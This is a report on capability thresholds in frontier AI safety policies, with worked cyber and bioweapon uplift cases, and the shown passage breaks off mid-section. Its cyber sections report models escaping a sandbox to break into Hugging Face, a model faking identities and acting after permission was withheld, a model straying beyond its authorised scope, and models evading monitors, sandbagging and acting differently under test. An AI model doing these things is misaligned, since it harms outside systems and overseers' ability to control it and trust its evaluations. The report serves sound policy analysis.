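# Capability thresholds for safe AI deployment, and how they could be set for AI tools used in human thinking

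## What a capability threshold is and what being below it means

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which an AI system needs added safeguards, or at which its developer may not deploy it at all. The thresholds cover abilities that could help cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or guiding an untrained person through making a biological weapon. Companies that build the most advanced general-purpose models, known as frontier AI, publish such thresholds in safety policies. They test new models against the thresholds to help decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance that an ability leads to harm, such as training a model to refuse certain requests or restricting who may use it.

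The reason for these thresholds is that nobody can yet calculate how much harm a new model will do, but testers can find out, at least roughly, what it can do. If a model is not capable enough to cause a given harm, its developer can stop worrying about that harm and turn to others. How far this holds depends on how the threshold is worded and how good the tests are.

### Capability, risk and compute

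*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) sorts thresholds by what they measure. A risk threshold is a stated limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, whatever the system's abilities. Aviation regulators, for example, set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. They can do this because they have data from real flights and understand how aircraft fail. A compute threshold is a limit on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It serves as a proxy for ability, since models trained with more computation have tended to be more capable. A capability threshold, which is based on what a model can do, falls between the two. A model's abilities are a more direct indicator of harm than the size of its training run, but they are not an estimate of the harm itself.

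Capability thresholds became the most common type in company policies largely because the alternatives, compute and risk thresholds, work less well in practice. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), an issue brief from an association of large developers that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, sets out the trade-off. Compute is easy to count but is an unreliable measure of danger. Better algorithms allow a developer to build a risky system with less computation than people once thought necessary, and a very large model may have only harmless abilities. Risk is the ultimate concern, but frontier AI has no long accident record from which to estimate it, and its failures may be of kinds nobody has seen before. Testers can measure abilities now, though the brief notes that ability alone leaves out context. A model that is good at finding software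 flaws poses a different risk inside a company's own security team than on the open internet.

The Forum's members have an interest in thresholds they can accept, so it matters that others give a similar account. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung would use compute only as an initial filter to identify models of concern, and regard both risk and capability thresholds as proper grounds for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, says companies use capability levels as a proxy for risk, presuming that the danger past a certain level is unacceptable unless they add protections. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers still mostly express the risk they will accept through capability thresholds, whereas established risk management standards start from an explicit method for working out what is tolerable.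 The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes that none of these terms has a universally accepted definition.

### What the companies have committed to

METR, a non-profit that researches the safety of frontier models, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and Anthropic piloted the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, as the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) announced. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits each company to setting thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to withholding a model altogether if no mitigation can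 keep its risks below them. Companies may define these thresholds by a model's capabilities, its estimated risk or the setting in which people will use it, as long as it is possible to assess whether a model has breached them. Four more companies signed later. By December 2025, twelve developers had published policies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI.

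METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve policies on nine points. All of them describe deployment safeguards, some form of accountability and a way of updating the policy. Eleven cover protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Nine contain capability thresholds (those of Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA do not). Nine give conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development. The thresholds most often concern help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

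METR recorded whether each element was present. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the organisation SaferAI tried to grade how much the same twelve companies had committed to. They drew up 65 weighted criteria from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. Two researchers divided the first round of scoring between them, on a scale from 0 to 100%, and two others reviewed every score. Firm commitments earned more than phrases like "may consider". Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI had 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%.

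Those figures need care because they measure companies against a standard from industries with decades of practice, which the researchers themselves call aspirational. The researchers scored documents, so a company can score badly despite good habits if its policy is thin, or score well on a detailed policy it ignores. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third. The scores also predate the third version of Anthropic's policy, published in February 2026. The study's "peer ceiling" is a better guide. It is the score of an imaginary company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion. That company would reach 51%, so much of the shortfall is in things that some competitor has already promised to do.

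The picture is less encouraging for thresholds, which fall under risk analysis and evaluation, where even the peer ceiling is only 28%. No company states the risk it will tolerate as a combination of probability and severity. Eight of the twelve score 10% or less on numerical thresholds, and many rely on wording such as "meaningful uplift" without explaining how much is meaningful. Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with the AI system than with the means they already had. Pistillo reports the same complaint from other critics, who doubt that outside observers could agree on whether a model had crossed such a threshold.

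Legislators have nonetheless begun to build on these documents. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes their thresholds, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. Signatories of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached.

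### A trigger and a safe line

Developers use capability thresholds for two purposes, often without separating them. One is to trigger action. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes an "if-then" structure in which, if a model reaches a named ability, the developer assesses it more closely, adds safeguards, and then judges whether the remaining risk is low enough for release. This lets a company decide its response before the danger exists, without adding protections that no current model needs.

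An if-then rule of this kind covers only the models that cross the line. Developers tend to also conclude that a model below the line is safe to release without the extra protections. This reasoning, that a system is safe because it cannot cause the harm in question, is called the inability argument. Stelling and colleagues list it among the standard arguments in a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system poses acceptable risk. The usual alternatives are that safeguards would contain a capable model, or that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful.

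The same level of ability can serve both as a trigger for safeguards and as a line below which a model is treated as safe, but mistakes in the two uses have different consequences. If the trigger is set too low, the developer pays for safeguards that nobody needed, whereas if the safe line is set too high, a dangerous model can be released without safeguards and without anyone checking for the danger. A threshold supports the inability argument only if the harm cannot happen without the ability it marks. Google DeepMind defines its "critical capability levels" with this aim. It identifies the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then the minimal set of capabilities a model must have to follow them. If the list of paths is complete, a model without those capabilities cannot cause the harm. If the list misses a path, the threshold may still work as a trigger for the known dangers,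 but a model below it could be dangerous.

### What "below the threshold" takes for granted

Even when a threshold is well placed, "below the threshold" means roughly that the model did not show enough ability to cause a particular harm when certain testers tried certain methods on a certain date. People tend to drop these qualifications when they repeat the result.

Each threshold has to be for a named harm, and companies name different harms. Google DeepMind has thresholds for harmful manipulation, while Meta's policy covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, so a model could be below all of Meta's thresholds and still be highly manipulative. A company can also change its list. The March 2025 edition of METR's comparison lists persuasion among the categories in OpenAI's framework, but the December edition, which covers the framework's second version, does not. Stelling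 and colleagues found no company with a committed process for discovering harms that nobody has thought of yet.

A result also depends on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tooling or further training used to bring out the most a model can do in a test. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability or because the testers elicited it poorly, and it might even be hiding what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. Failure therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability. Seven of the twelve policies in METR's comparison include an intention to elicit full capabilities. Magic and xAI have thresholds but, by METR's count, no such intention, which makes a result below their thresholds hard to interpret. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90% for explaining its elicitation methods and gave five companies 0%. The problem is made worse because the company that runs the test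 usually wants to release the model. Respondents to the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) warned that companies may underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a threshold.

A finding that a model is below a threshold can become outdated. Even if the model's weights stay the same after release, programmers build better software around it, eliciting its abilities gets easier, and attackers become more skilled. Naver commits to re-evaluating every three months, or sooner if performance rises sixfold. Few other companies are as specific. METR credits nine policies with a commitment on the timing or frequency of evaluations, but Stelling and colleagues scored seven of the twelve companies at 10% or less for a regular schedule, so some of those commitments must be weak. Nine companies scored 10% or less on monitoring changes outside the model, such as attackers'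 growing skill.

The threshold can also move. Some companies measure a model against a fixed point, as Anthropic did when it compared the risk of a model without safeguards to a 2023 baseline. Others measure marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what is already available, including other companies' models. By this measure, a model can be far more capable than last year's and still fall below the threshold because its competitors have improved too. The Frontier Model Forum calls the result "risk creep", in which many small increases add up to a large one without any of them crossing a threshold. A fixed baseline avoids this, but a company will find it hard to keep to one if its competitors do not.

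### General models, narrow systems and cognitive tools

Nearly all of this work concerns general capability, which is ability across many kinds of task. A chatbot has general capability if it can draft a complaint to a landlord, correct a spreadsheet formula and plan a week of meals. The Seoul commitments apply only to general-purpose systems like this. A narrow system is built for a single kind of task or data, like a phone app that identifies a bird from a recording of its song. The app may be better at that than any chatbot and useless for everything else, so people can learn little about what it can do from an overall measure of ability.

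Capability thresholds are harder to apply to cognitive tools, which people use as part of remembering, reasoning, writing or deciding. An everyday example is an email program that suggests the rest of a sentence as its user types. Companies now set thresholds mostly for catastrophic harms, whether a tool is built on a general model or a narrow one. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that its members use their frameworks for risks that are severe, large in scale and possibly irreversible. A tool that slowly made its user worse at judging arguments would fall far below those thresholds. Making the tool less capable might not help, either. A weak system is less useful to an attacker, but it may give worse advice to a person who trusts it. The policies leave open whether developers can make a tool safe for close use by limiting what it can do.

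## Cyberattack capability: showing that a model is below a threshold, and the case of GPT-6 Astra

Cyberattack is a useful case for examining the inability argument because testers can have a model attack real or realistic software and watch whether it breaks in. It is also the first area where OpenAI placed a model, GPT-6 Astra, at the highest level in its safety policy. OpenAI then released the model.

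### How the argument works

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, worked with the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, to turn the argument into a template for developers. According to AISI's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, developers already make this argument implicitly whenever they use capability tests to show that a system is safe. The template, *Safety Case Template for Frontier AI*, uses a safety engineering notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence, in which the writer splits a broad claim into narrower ones until test results can support each one.

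The developer's broad claim is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. To support it, the developer lists the ways harm could occur, known as risk models. Each specifies an attacker, a method and a target. In one example, the AI system helps a person without technical training find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. A complete list would be very long, so the developer argues that only the easiest risk models matter, because a system that can't enable those is very unlikely to enable harder ones.

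The developer then turns each risk model into proxy tasks, which are harmless tasks on which success indicates a dangerous ability. For cyberattack these are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a contestant breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. The developer has to justify the choice of tasks with expert opinion or baseline experiments. Finally, the developer decides whether the tests will be automatic, automatic with human oversight, or experiments that measure how much the model helps a person. The results go into the argument, along with evidence that the testers brought out the model's full ability.

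If the model fails the proxy tasks, the argument is that it cannot do them and so cannot carry out the easiest attacks. It therefore cannot carry out the harder ones either, and the risk is acceptable. Laying out each step lets a critic point to the exact one they doubt. AISI leaves open where the threshold should be.

### Where the argument can fail

AISI considers the template good enough for low-ability systems, but says confidence in it should fall as test results approach the threshold. A model that fails every beginner's exercise leaves a wide margin for error. The margin is narrower for a model that solves half of the hard exercises, so each weakness in the chain matters more.

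The list of risk models may be incomplete. Sorting them by difficulty also tends to assume that what is hard for human hackers is hard for a model. A model could fail at something a human beginner does easily and still succeed at an attack that takes a person years of training. Proxy tasks can also mislead, because a practice system with a planted flaw is guaranteed to have a solution and leaves out the old software and careless employees found in a real company's network.

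Elicitation is a deeper problem, because an inability argument requires an upper limit on what a model can do, and tests don't provide one. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), testers use the model's strongest settings, a version that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks). Even then, OpenAI treats a one-time result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because elicitation methods and the tools around a model keep improving.

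The model may also distort the result. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic's 2026 risk report allows for the possibility that models deliberately underperform on dangerous-capability tests, either because a person told them to or of their own accord. If a model did this undetected, every later step in the argument would rely on a false result.

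### What zero successes can prove

Even with perfect tasks and an honest model, testers can miss a capability by chance. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of breaking into a certain kind of system each time it tries, and that the attempts are independent. The probability that it fails 30 times in a row is 0.99^30, or about 74%. Testers who ran 30 trials would therefore probably see no success, and might report that the model cannot do the task. An attacker who made 300 attempts with the same model would fail every time with probability 0.99^300, or about 5%, and so would have about a 95% chance of at least one success.

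Testers don't know a model's true success rate, but they can use their results to estimate how high it could be. If the model fails all n trials, the highest plausible rate is the p at which n straight failures would have a 5% chance of happening, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For large n, p is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 30 trials without a success, the rate could plausibly still be as high as 9.5%, and ruling out a 1% rate takes 299 such trials.

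| Trials without a success | Highest plausible success rate | Chance that 300 attempts at that rate succeed at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 95% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 26% |
| 17,500 | 0.017% | 5% |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be zero. Still, testers need thousands of trials to be confident that an attacker would probably fail in all 300 attempts, which is hard to arrange when one trial can take a model many hours.

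The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, which real attempts are not. A 1% average over 100 systems could mean that the model always breaks into one of them and never into the other 99. Repeating a failed attack would then be pointless, but an attacker who could choose the target would need far fewer than 300 tries. Attackers also learn from failed attacks, but on a live network those failures may alert the defenders, so 300 attempts against a company are much harder to make than 300 attempts on a copy of its software at home.

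A few dozen failures therefore don't justify concluding that a model cannot do a task. A more accurate report would give the highest success rate consistent with the trials and compare it with the number of attempts a realistic attacker could make. OpenAI already does something similar for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. In one evaluation in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model passes only if none of an attacker's n attempts gets unsafe help from it.

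### High and Critical

In the second version of its framework, published in April 2025, OpenAI said its models' limitations had so far given it confidence that they were safe to deploy, even without safeguards. It also said that it would soon be unable to rely on those limitations.

The framework covers severe harm, meaning events that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk from it meets five criteria:

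- Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the threat could cause harm on the scale just described.
- Net new: people could not bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools available in about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: the harm is felt at once, or there is no feasible way to put it right.

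The three areas that qualified were biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The criteria exclude harms that build up gradually and can be undone. The same revision dropped persuasion.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two thresholds for each tracked area. A High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and a Critical capability could introduce unprecedented ones. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the High threshold if it removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice.

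A model reaches Critical if it can, without human help, produce working zero-day exploits for flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems. Zero-day exploits are attacks that use flaws the software's makers do not yet know about. A model also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

The boundary between High and Critical is not entirely clear. When OpenAI was preparing for its first High models, it described them as able to develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or to help with complex, stealthy intrusions, which already sounds close to Critical. The levels differ mostly in how many systems the model can attack, how serious the flaws are, and how much human help it needs, but the framework gives no numbers for any of these.

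A High model needs strong security during development and safeguards against misuse before external release. A model rated High in cybersecurity also needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI's own rule is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

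OpenAI uses both automated tests and slower expert studies to judge whether a model has reached a threshold. Each automated test has a score set in advance as a warning sign. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. Company leaders then decide, and a board committee oversees them.

### From High to Critical in seven months

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, as a precaution, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It had already been planning as though each new model could reach that level. When results are near a threshold, it is sensible for a developer to add safeguards once it can no longer argue convincingly that the model lacks the ability, without waiting for proof that the model has it. OpenAI later assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, its main model in the summer of 2026, as High.

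Astra went through the same two stages at the next level. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the unreleased model's preliminary test results and expert assessments were strong enough that the company could not rule out Critical capability. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model had reached the Critical threshold.

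Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. On this test, Astra did far better than Sol with much less computation, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also found new flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and combined them into working attacks on each.

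Outside tests also showed a large improvement, but with clearer limits. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports that the average success rate on its simulated attack scenarios rose from 27% for Sol to 59% for Astra. On a separate test using real software and hardware with no planted flaws, Astra failed to solve most of the medium and hard challenges, and neither model solved any in the top tier. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, another exploit test.

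These results show that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software. OpenAI described attacks on only a few systems, so whether Astra can do this at "all severity levels" in "many" critical systems is a matter of judgement. The company was still right to decide before the evidence was complete, because waiting for proof about many systems would have left a very capable model under weaker controls.

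Stronger evidence for the other route to Critical came three months later. AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, a cyber range, which is a simulated company network for practising attacks. Its earlier range, The Last Ones, simulated a small, weakly defended network, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April. Zero Energy had stronger security and no planted route in. AISI gave the models one objective, administrative control of the network's research section, and no instructions on how to reach it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to complete the range.

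On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that both models had solved the range in every completed run, while Sol had failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports 12 successes in 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 in 11 for GPT-6 Astra, with one further run lost to an unrelated fault. By the same method as before, 12 successes in 12 runs mean that the true success rate is very likely above 78%. Sol's failures are harder to interpret, but if it also had 12 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be as high as 22%.

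Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the test's limitations. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and the network had automated protection but no security staff responding to the attack. Some standard protections were off, the network was small, and it used no cloud services, which is unusual for a modern company. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, though no login credentials. The result closely fits the wording of the second route to Critical, because the models devised their own way through a hardened network when given a single goal. It doesn't show whether they could do the same while security staff were trying to stop them.

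OpenAI only partly followed its instruction to halt development. In August it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Smaller-scale training then continued, while the largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after first saying that the model might be Critical.

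The framework allows release once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so the release did not violate it. But OpenAI wrote the standard, judged that its safeguards met it, and stood to gain from the release. OpenAI had also said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It was still planning that update on 18 August, and two weeks later it rated Astra using the 2025 definitions.

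The safeguards had real drawbacks. OpenAI estimated that monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitored. It limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI also warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, even work unrelated to security. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. The remaining 8.5% would be alarming if refusals were the only protection, so OpenAI also uses automated filters and account checks.

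### An intrusion by models below Critical

The most serious known incident of 2026 involving OpenAI's models happened before any of them had a Critical rating. In July, models other than Astra escaped their isolated test environment during a cyber evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, looking for information that would help them with the evaluation. *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*, an article in the Russian magazine Профиль, identifies them as GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, and says they gained access to a limited set of data and several accounts.

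The weakness here was in when OpenAI's safeguards applied, more than in its thresholds. A High rating never implied that a model could not break into a company, and the damage was far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But OpenAI required the safeguards for external release and large-scale internal use, and a model has to be tested before either. Good elicitation also requires a version that rarely refuses, so testers may be working with the model in its most dangerous form. OpenAI says later tests suggest that its safeguards for public use at the time would have prevented the intrusion. If so, Sol was more dangerous in the evaluation than in public use.

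OpenAI's 2025 framework had warned of the general danger that a model with strong cyber abilities and enough autonomy might get past the company's own sandboxing (isolation from other systems) and monitoring, and so undermine its control over every other risk. But OpenAI's protections during tests did not match that warning. The company acknowledged in August that its monitoring had concentrated on what it considered the riskiest work, and had not covered every training run and internal use involving tools.

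The incident also showed that a model's capability level alone is a poor guide to what it will do. OpenAI afterwards built a test in which models faced very hard or impossible tasks and could attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, Sol attempted an attack in 56% of runs, while Astra, the more capable model, never did.

However, the reasoning about zero successes also applies to misbehaviour. A model that never misbehaves in a limited number of trials may still do so in millions of uses. A week after Astra's release, OpenAI added a note to its system card that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Other tests had already found failures. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by Socket, a security company that sells protection against such attacks, cites outside evaluations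 in the same system card. In those simulations, Astra attacked software maintainers, created fake identities, and sometimes asked for permission, received none, and went ahead anyway.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the company had shelved the model because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A capability threshold could not have prompted this decision, because Critical is the top of OpenAI's scale and the company had already released a model at that level. Once a developer accepts that a Critical model can be safe with enough safeguards, it cannot use the threshold to tell a well-behaved Critical model from a badly behaved one.

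OpenAI's rules moved in the same direction. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an aspiration, since AI models are harder to reason about than aircraft or nuclear plants. By 18 November, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and again before release. The company now believed that frontier training should have no live internet access. It monitored all internal uses that involved tools, and used its strongest models to look for weaknesses in the containment.

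At each stage, OpenAI now asks whether the combined protections are enough for what a model can do and what it has access to. These checks begin before anyone uses the model for practical work, which corrects the main fault that the July intrusion exposed. OpenAI still decides for itself whether the protections are enough, but ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company agreed in November to give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire deep access to its internal models and systems. In the same week, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face intrusion was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

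This new approach still requires some claims about what a model cannot do, as AISI had predicted for cases built on safeguards. If OpenAI relies on monitoring, for example, it has to argue that the model cannot evade the monitors. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that the model could sometimes evade them when researchers instructed it to try.

### Models that recognise tests

The more a developer relies on behavioural tests, the more it matters whether models behave the same way outside them. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes an early study from 2025 in which nine models read 1,000 transcripts and judged whether each came from a test or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of models carrying out tasks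 with tools. The models answered "test" too often, so some of their apparent skill at spotting tests came from a bias towards that answer.

A model can behave differently when it recognises a test. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the responses of Anthropic's model mentioned a possible test in about 13% of cases, and that the model generally behaved unusually well afterwards. When Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with artificial scenarios, misbehaviour increased in some cases, though the model still behaved at least as well as its predecessors. Its good record was therefore due partly to test awareness and partly to real improvement.

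According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI reported in early December 2026 that each generation of models was better than the last at noticing made-up data, or obstacles that seemed designed to provoke a particular response. A test that seemed realistic to one generation could therefore look artificial to the next.

The evidence behind the announcement included a study, published on 3 November, in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar real coding work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' written reasoning mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

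This seems to have happened because the models often misunderstood the test's purpose. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they treated the genuine warnings as a trick. The researchers note that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately, and that six models are a small sample. Still, the error was in the opposite direction from Sonnet 4.5's, so a developer cannot correct for test awareness just by assuming that models behave somewhat worse in real use than in tests.

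With capability thresholds, the dangerous error is to judge a model weaker than it is. OpenAI found that when it told Astra to underperform in evaluations, the model could do so without OpenAI's monitors noticing. The monitors look for signs of misbehaviour in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, and Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. Rediff reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, feared this would get worse. He was responding to reports that Astra does part of its reasoning in internal computations that produce no readable text.

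OpenAI's findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade its monitors, so they are evidence that the model can hide, not that it tends to. But an inability argument has to rule out even the ability to hide. Under the 2025 framework, testers have two remedies for deliberate underperformance. They can find an elicitation method that overcomes it, or use a conservative upper estimate based on results where the model did not hold back. Both require testers to tell when a model is holding back, and OpenAI's monitors could not do this with Astra.

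## Biological weapons: thresholds defined by how much a model helps a novice

Developers define their biological thresholds by uplift, the difference a model makes to what a person with little training can do. They use this measure because they mainly fear such a person having expert advice at every step. Testers also cannot safely check whether a model can make a biological weapon, as they can check whether it can break into a practice network. A realistic test would be dangerous and illegal, and the model would need a person or connected equipment to do the laboratory work.

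### Measuring a person with a model

A high score on biology questions shows that a model has knowledge, but to get a result in the laboratory, a person still has to ask the right question, notice when the answer is wrong, and carry out the steps by hand. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, point out that many benchmarks consist of expert-written questions full of technical terms, yet people often use the scores to predict how useful a model is to novices. An expert can recognise a bad answer and ask again, but a novice may be unable to do either, so the same model could help a trained biologist a great deal and a beginner hardly at all.

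Uplift also depends on how one measures it. If a person's chance of completing a task is p₀ without the model and p₁ with it, the uplift could be the ratio p₁/p₀ or the difference p₁ − p₀, and these can rank two models' danger in opposite orders. If 1,000 people tried the task, a model that raised their chance from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 would multiply the expected successes by ten but add only about one, while a model that raised it from 20% to 40% would double them and add 200. A usable threshold therefore has to specify the person, the task, the means of comparison and the amount of help, including whether that amount is a ratio or a difference.

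According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025) on biosafety, most policies published by AI developers include some version of a threshold based on whether a model significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources. The Forum warns that information alone may not be enough, since a person also needs materials and a laboratory. It therefore recommends using the threshold mainly to decide when to assess a model further or add safeguards.

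### Three companies' wording

The table compares the novice thresholds of three companies. Anthropic's wording comes from the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July. OpenAI's comes from the second version of its framework and Google DeepMind's from the third version of its own, which are the versions METR compared in December 2025.

| | Anthropic, CB-1 | OpenAI, High | Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 |
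|---|---|---|---|
| Who is helped | "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree | "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" | "low to medium resourced actors" |
| Compared with what | Not stated for this level; in 2025, the online resources of 2023 | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | A baseline without generative AI |
| How much help | "significantly help" | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Enough to add "expected harm at severe scale" |
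| To do what | Create or obtain, and deploy, chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential | Create known biological or chemical threats | Develop, prepare or carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat |

Google DeepMind defines the person being helped by their resources, while OpenAI and Anthropic use education. A trained biologist with no money would therefore count as a low-resourced actor but not as a novice. The thresholds also cover different tasks. A model that could help someone make a known agent but not use it would cross OpenAI's threshold, but perhaps not Anthropic's, which includes deploying the agent.

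The choice of baseline can matter even more. An earlier baseline produces a larger measured uplift, because the person in the comparison has weaker tools. Amazon's policy uses whatever is publicly available at the time as its baseline, which leaves it open to risk creep. A baseline fixed to a particular year avoids that, but the Frontier Model Forum worries that it may become too rigid as the world changes.

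None of the three companies quantifies how much help would cross its threshold, and the Forum acknowledges that developers have to judge for themselves what is "significant". Google DeepMind comes closest to setting a risk threshold, but it does not specify how much extra harm is too much.

OpenAI's higher biological level, Critical, includes models that can complete the whole process without human intervention when connected to laboratory equipment.

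### From question sets to laboratory trials

Developers usually start with question sets, which are cheap and quick to run. These are most useful when a model does badly, because a model that cannot answer basic questions can hardly teach a beginner, while a high score is much weaker evidence that a model can teach one. Hong and colleagues note that leading models already outperform experts on several biology benchmarks, so question sets are now less useful.

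The next step is expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model and judge how good that help is. They can recognise a correct plan, but they may ask better questions than a novice would, and they can only guess how far a novice would get with the answers.

Controlled uplift trials measure how much a model helps by randomly assigning people to work with or without it. Most public trials have tested only planning or finding information. According to Hong and colleagues, earlier hands-on studies were rare and either had at most ten participants or covered only short tasks. Other studies examine biological design tools, which are narrow systems that need different tests from chatbots.

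The Frontier Model Forum recommends combining several kinds of evidence, because a single test is unlikely to show whether a model has crossed the threshold. It also concedes that nobody yet knows which combination is enough.

### The trial with 153 novices

Hong and colleagues ran their trial in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. They describe it as the largest and longest of its kind. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the developers of the models, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board, but it had no authority over the design.

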